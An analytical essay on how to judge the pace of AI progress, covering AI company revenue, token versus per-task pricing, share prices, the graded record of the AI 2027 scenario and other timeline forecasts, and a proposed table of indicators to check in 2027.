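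Todd also asked what would happen once Anthropic earned most of the revenue. It might keep growing tenfold a year, which would be a real acceleration for the industry, or slow to OpenAI's rate because it had few customers left to win from rivals. In the third quarter Anthropic earned about 63% of the two companies' combined revenue, and both grew by nearly half. Their total rose by 48%, which is equivalent to growing about 4.8-fold in a year, almost the same rate as in 2025. So far this suggests that Anthropic is slowing to OpenAI's rate, but it is only one quarter and depends on a leaked figure for OpenAI. The total also leaves out Google, so any customer who moves from Gemini to Claude adds to it without spending more on AI.

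### The price of a token and the price of a task

AI companies charge by the token, so token prices are easy to collect. But a customer who wants a finished job cares about the price of that job, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it succeeds. If the customer retries until the job is right, and attempts succeed independently, the expected price of a finished job is the price of one attempt divided by the success rate. This invented comparison also includes $10 per attempt for the time someone spends checking it.

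| | Old model | New model X | New model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 | $20 |
| Tokens per attempt | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Price per attempt | $2 | $5 | $2 |
| Success rate | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| AI price per finished task | $4.00 | $6.25 | $2.50 |
| Price including checking | $24.00 | $18.75 | $15.00 |

X costs half as much per token as the old model, but the AI bill for each finished task is 56% higher because X uses more tokens to work through the problem. X still saves the customer money because it fails less often and so needs less checking. Y costs twice as much per token but is the best buy. Someone who tracked only token prices would rank the three models wrongly.

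The same thing happens on real tests. For example, GPT-6 Astra cost more on ARC-AGI-3 at low effort than in its best run. Token prices also don't measure the most important kind of progress, which is new capabilities, because a task that no model could do last year had no AI price to compare with.

The Irish Times reports Anthropic's claim that a model it launched in September completes tasks 40% more cheaply than the one before. If every customer switched, they would have to buy two-thirds more tasks (1 / 0.6 = 1.67) to keep Anthropic's revenue level. Revenue can therefore stay flat while AI does much more work. It can also rise without any benefit to customers if their bills go up because models use more tokens to reach the same answer.

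Todd watches a third price, the cost of renting AI chips. It had been falling by around 30% a year as chips improved, then rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. The rise is consistent with better models making each chip more valuable, but a shortage of chips would have the same effect, so rental prices need the same caution as revenue.

### Spending and share prices record expectations

Large capital commitments show how much work a company's managers expect AI to do over the life of the contracts. *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that by the end of September the company had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. This is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and some of the contracts run to 2045. Anthropic's managers know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, so their confidence is some evidence of progress, but they would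 sign the same contracts if they had misjudged the demand.

Investment and revenue also partly overlap as evidence. Ehsan notes that Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and also sell it computing power, so some of their investment comes back to them as cloud revenue. Treating investment, cloud sales and data centres as three separate signs of demand would count some of the same money more than once.

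Share prices are an even less direct indicator of what models can do. In a standard simplified formula, a share's price equals next year's payment to shareholders divided by the difference between the return they require and the growth they expect in that payment. For a payment of $1, a required return of 8% and growth of 4%, the price is $25. If higher interest rates push the required return to 9%, the price falls by a fifth, to $20, even though expectations for the company and its technology haven't changed.

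When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the Nasdaq index was more than 11% below its early October level, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Reporters linked the fall to borrowing costs, an inflation figure, the debt behind new data centres and doubts about when those centres would pay off. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a reprinted CBS story, adds the sudden departure of Nvidia's chief executive and fears of new regulation after the US midterm elections. These explanations are partly guesswork, but none of them measures what a model can do. During the same weeks, GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor's ARC-AGI-3 score by almost eight points in the same harness.

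Share prices can move when AI capability hasn't changed. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and closed 13% lower at $97.17, though Claude was no less capable. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge that arose because investors valued the company more highly. Most of the loss therefore reflects investors' optimism and is not evidence that AI doesn't work.

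A market fall can still affect capability later. If lenders demand higher interest, or a data centre company has to cancel its share sale, developers may have less computing power for the models of 2028. A drop in chip orders would be a reason to expect slower progress then, but it wouldn't be evidence about the models people can use now.

The same caution will apply to Anthropic's shares. Ya Libnan cites a study by the bank Truist of 32 of the largest share listings ever, in which more than half of the companies lost at least 50% of their market value at some point in the first year. If Anthropic's share price halves in 2027, that will be typical of a very large listing, though journalists will probably call it a verdict on AI.

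## Comparing results with forecasts made in advance

Opinions about AI, like share prices, often shift when results differ from what people expected. If the longest task that AI can do reliably goes from one hour to three, the result will astonish someone who expected two hours and disappoint someone who expected six. Many people found GPT-5 disappointing although it was close to the trend.

People rarely remember exactly what they expected, and a vague memory is easy to adjust afterwards. A forecast can be scored fairly only if somebody wrote it down beforehand, with a value and a date. The score also depends on how hard the questions were. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Someone who predicted every year that the next best model would beat the last would have a better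 record, but those forecasts would not have been informative.

### How AI 2027 has fared

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. In this scenario, AI progresses during 2027 from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at almost all mental work. The scenario also included many numerical predictions for specific dates before 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the predictions for 2025 with what happened. They concluded in February 2026 that progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

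A pace of 1 means that events kept to the timetable. If something takes eight months instead of the four in the scenario, the pace is 0.5. The measures differed a great deal:

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

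The coding miss may partly reflect the benchmark, since at least 16% of its problems had seriously flawed tests.

A note added in July raised the overall figure to about 75%. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a range of 70–90%. Stretching the scenario's timetable from April 2025 shows how much the grade matters:

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
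|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

This assumes a constant pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so at 65% they estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead.

The forecasters graded themselves, which is a problem because the result depends on the grader's choices. Seven of the 15 predictions graded in February concerned computing power, so the AI Futures Project averaged over categories, which gave 58–66%. Averaging over individual predictions would have been more flattering, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. On METR's 80% time horizon they reported two grades, because the curve they had published in 2025 contained an error. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve and 1.04 times the pace of a central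 run of their April 2025 forecasting model, taken from the runs that match the scenario's timing. A strict grader would use the published curve, since that was the forecast people read.

In August the AI Futures Project also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computing, most of which had been on pace. Some of the rise from 65% may therefore come from the change of method. But there is little sign that the team's grading was unusually lenient. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), written by an outside reader, found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. Being one month behind after about six months is a pace of 83%, which is higher than the team's own February grade.

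Second Thoughts raised a better objection. The 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centres, but the measure that matters most to the scenario is uplift, or how much AI speeds up its own development, and the grade for uplift was only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. Suppose forecasters expect uplift to rise from 1.3 to 1.7, then decide that it really started at 1.0 and has now reached 1.38. It has risen by 0.38, almost the 0.4 they predicted, but 1.38 is only a fifth of the way from 1.3 to 1.7. Their reply is a fair defence of the predicted rate, but they were still wrong about the level.

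The grades are limited evidence for two more reasons. First, *AI 2027* was never its authors' median forecast. In a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a sceptic's list, one of them put the scenario at roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he thought it about 80% likely that events would move more slowly. Second, the scenario is fairly ordinary until early 2027, when progress becomes explosive. The predictions that most people care about have therefore not come due, and one of Second Thoughts' readers pointed out that a good record on the first part does not imply a good record on the second.

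### A year's forecast nearly used up in 18 days

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. The institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's tests by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and 3 among members of the public.

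On 8 May METR added a preview of Claude Mythos, with a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's forecast, and the experts' forecast was only 18 minutes higher, with more than seven months to go.

The median expert expected the record to rise from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is 1.2 doublings, or about one every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend. At the faster pace seen since 2024, a doubling every four months, the record would have reached 6.4 hours.

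In the panel's defence, the jump did not represent 18 days of progress. Anthropic had announced Mythos on 7 April, before the survey began, but METR had not yet published its measurement. The question may also never get a clear answer, because Mythos was the last model METR added before its tests ran out of hard tasks. Even the existing result is less clear than it looks, since Naam shows the same model at 4 hours on his version of METR's chart. By that figure, the experts' forecast has already proved too low.

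### Company promises with dates

OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced that it had one. Its *Research acceleration* post describes a system that does well-defined tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time, under human direction. OpenAI did the measuring itself, and in its later data, agents working alone in October succeeded on 35% of tasks that take people 4–8 hours. This doesn't contradict the announcement, since an intern may have help, but the goal had no required success rate, so it is hard to say what result would have contradicted it.

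The next target is an AI researcher by March 2028 that should "further progress on deep learning and alignment", as quoted by The Indian Express. Anyone who wants to judge in 2028 whether this target was met should decide now how often the AI must succeed and how much help it may have.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, counts one hit among five settled predictions. The misses include the claims that AI would write 90% of code and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its one-in-five rate doesn't estimate how often company leaders are right. The verdict on agents is also debatable, since Lifland and Kokotajlo graded a very similar prediction of their own, that AIs in 2025 would "function more like employees", as fairly accurate. Companies can also be too cautious.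 OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries" in 2026 looks modest after the autumn's mathematical results.

Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* turned this into a testable claim and gave it about a 6% chance. If the claim proves false, a forecaster who said 6% deserves 1.9 times as much credit as one who said 50% (0.94 / 0.50). If it proves true, the forecaster who said 50% deserves 8.3 times as much credit (0.50 / 0.06). Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it had added intermediate predictions that people could check along the way.

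### Opposite moves on overlapping evidence

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the predicted date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and July 2026, when it stood at August 2028. Over nearly the same months, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised the level of technological importance they expected AI to reach by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are at 7 and the rise of humans is at 10. Individual forecasts moved in both directions, with 15% of those who answered both times going up by more than one level and 11% going down by more than one.

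The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts both later and earlier. Its December 2025 model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model did. By April 2026, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had brought his median forecast forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group moved its dates slightly earlier. Three methods of forecasting coding automation had given similar results, and the team felt somewhat more confident.

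Then METR published its study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from it, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. That is about the doubled pace METR reported divided by the 1.2 times pace that would remain without AI. A speed-up of that size would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of reaching it by November was less than 4%. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%.

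Much of the delay in December 2025 came from the assumption that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. METR's finding, if correct, contradicts that assumption. An older forecast by Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, had a similar problem. A reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective which found that she was close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year when the true figure was 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement, and 200% to a 243-fold one. Such an error can remain even when several forecasting methods agree, because they may share the same bad input.

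### Different milestones or different beliefs?

Much of the difference between published dates comes from forecasters using different milestones. As Zvi Mowshowitz notes, "timelines" can mean the time until a certain AI exists, until it affects the physical world, or until people can no longer change course.

| Milestone | What it takes | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | One system passes a set of specific tests | August 2028 (Metaculus, July 2026) |
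| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 35–65% before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) |

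The tests in the Metaculus question include a kind of Turing test and an old video game, so the question's date can slip simply because nobody has run them on one system, which would not be evidence about capability.

In the last two rows, the forecasters asked about beating top experts expect it some two decades sooner than the panel expects AI to beat 90% of professionals, which is an easier milestone. The panel's conditions on cost and commercial availability can hardly explain this gap, so most of it must be real disagreement. Some of it comes from timing, since the panel answered half a year before METR's report. The 2050 date is also conditional on a majority of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, and 2050 is the median date if it happens, so the chance by 2050 is roughly 40%.

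Forecasters who seem opposed sometimes hardly disagree. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's list, predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would not outperform most AI researchers or substantially speed up software projects. An *AI 2027* author who commented on the list agreed with most of it as his median case.

### How far should one report move a forecast?

Mowshowitz thinks the shift towards earlier dates is right, but he worries that some people are overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He is puzzled that METR's report was news to so many. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

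One of the AI Futures Project's calculations keeps only the runs of its model that match METR's estimate of a 1.7 speed-up, and gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. This treats the estimate as certain, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Suppose a forecaster gives a true speed-up of 1.7 a 4% chance, and thinks METR would have an 80% chance of reporting it if it were real and a 10% chance if it were not (the last two numbers are invented). METR's report then raises the forecaster's 4% to 25%, which still leaves a 75% chance that the speed-up is smaller. The group's simpler extrapolations range from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and most of them rely on the same few months of data from one company.

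Mother Jones, however, reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress, using a measure similar to METR's main one. Forecasters probably can't yet say which company is the exception.

### Writing down markers for 2027

Readers can do for themselves what most commentators don't:

1. Choose three or four indicators that measure different things.
2. For each, write down the value expected if progress is slower, the same or faster.
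3. Fix the date and the data source.
4. Decide beforehand which results would change your mind, and about what.

The table below leaves out METR's 80% horizon, though it would be a natural choice, because the lengths of one-month tasks are estimated rather than timed. Redwood Research used the horizon as a marker in August 2025 and thought 80% reliability on one-month tasks unlikely by the start of 2028. Mythos's 80% horizon is 3 hours, so reaching one month by then would now require a doubling about every three and a half months, only a little faster than the recent pace.

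| Indicator and source | Date | Slower | Same | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in the record on Epoch's index during 2027, both scores from one edition | 31 December 2027 | Under 10 points | 10–20 | Over 20 |
| Gain on Anthropic's index during 2027, released models only, from its model documentation | 31 December 2027 | Under 24 points | 24–38 | Over 38 |
| OpenAI agents' success alone on 4–8 hour tasks, from its research updates | June 2027 | Under 60% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
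| Anthropic's quarterly revenue, from its filings | Third quarter of 2027 | Under $50 billion | $50–110 billion | Over $110 billion |

The thresholds are judgement calls based largely on recent trends. Epoch's record has risen by about 15 points a year. Errors in the two scores can shift a year's gain by two points, and a release 60 days early or late can shift it by another 2.5, so a gain of 10 to 20 points counts as no change. For Anthropic, "same" means that the pace stays at about 31 points a year, which is about double the old pace of 16.4. The threshold of 24 is roughly halfway between the two. OpenAI's success rate would reach 70% in June if its log-odds kept rising as they did from March to October 2026. Anthropic's revenue would reach $79 billion a quarter if it kept growing by 47% every three months.

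The fourth step might look like this. "Faster" on both Epoch's index and OpenAI's tasks would persuade both me-too sceptics and cautious readers that the acceleration extends beyond one company and beyond benchmarks. "Slower" on Anthropic's index would be strong evidence against a lasting speed-up from AI-led research. If Anthropic's and Epoch's indexes both stay at "same", the likeliest explanation is that Anthropic was catching up or that its index favours its own models. Revenue alone should change people's views about use, but not about capability. If a company changes its method or stops publishing, the row stays blank, because anyone choosing a substitute in December 2027 would already know the answer.
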